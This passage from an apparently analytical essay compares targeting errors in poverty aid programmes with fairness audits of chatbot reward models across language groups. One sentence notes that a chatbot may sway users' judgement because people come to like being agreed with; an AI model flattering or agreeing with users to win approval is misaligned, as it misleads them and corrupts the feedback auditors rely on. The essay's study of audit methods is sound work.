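Doubling the programme helps poor people in B more than better predictions for B would, and it also helps poor people in A. But it leaves a poor person in B nearly three times as likely to be missed as one in A, up from twice as likely. Better predictions for B remove the inequality, partly by taking places from people in A.

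The right balance also depends on how the agency values its results. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a programme in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, using data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. A survey form cost $13 per household and the transfer was $100, both adjusted for local prices. The programme started with forms from 20 percent of households and places for 5 percent. When the aim was to reach as many poor households as possible, that balance between forms and places was already efficient, and a growing budget was best spent on both.

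The advice changed when they used a utility function under which a transfer is worth more the poorer its recipient is. With the function they chose, $100 is worth about seven times as much to someone who lives on $500 a year as to someone who lives on $1,000, although both are poor. Finding the very poorest then matters more, and much of the early budget should go to collecting data.

### Where the comparison with poverty scores breaks down

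An aid programme has a fixed number of places, so a place given to one family is denied to another. This is why better predictions for B raised the exclusion error in A. A reward model has no such quota, so giving a Kanuri speaker a good answer does not deny one to an English speaker. Groups still compete for annotators' time and for influence over a shared model, but *PAFO* suggests that one group can gain while another loses almost nothing. Parity gaps, the equality of exclusion and inclusion errors, and the case for widening coverage rather than improving prediction all depend on limited places, so none of them applies directly to reward models.

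Audits of reward models also usually lack a later measurement equivalent to consumption. A survey can measure what a family consumed, imperfectly but independently of the formula's prediction. Programs can check code, and clinicians can check medical advice, but an answer about religion or grief can only be tested against another person's judgement. The chatbot may also have influenced that judgement, since users can come to like being agreed with. For such questions, an auditor can use the second step to compare one group's opinion with another's, but not to determine which is mistaken.

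The most serious difference is that training moves a chatbot's answers away from the ones the auditor tested. Poverty formulas face only a milder form of this problem, when families hide their possessions. A sceptic could therefore conclude that developers should ignore the poverty record and simply test the finished chatbot, and there is good evidence for this view. Ryan and colleagues found that a reward model's bias between countries did not carry over to the chatbot, and Razin and colleagues showed that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a chatbot poorly. An error rate measured on fixed pairs of answers is therefore a much less reliable guide to results in practice than an exclusion error measured on a good survey.

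But the programmes that ran in Togo and Amsterdam support the sceptic's remedy, because tests of the model left out people who never reached it or changes that came after it, and only a check of the whole process could reveal them. An auditor who tests a chatbot directly still needs to include absent people, question the label and sample enough members of each group. Testing the reward model still helps find the cause of a gap, because a developer who sees only that Kanuri speakers get worse answers cannot tell whether to hire new annotators, retrain the reward model or stop training earlier.
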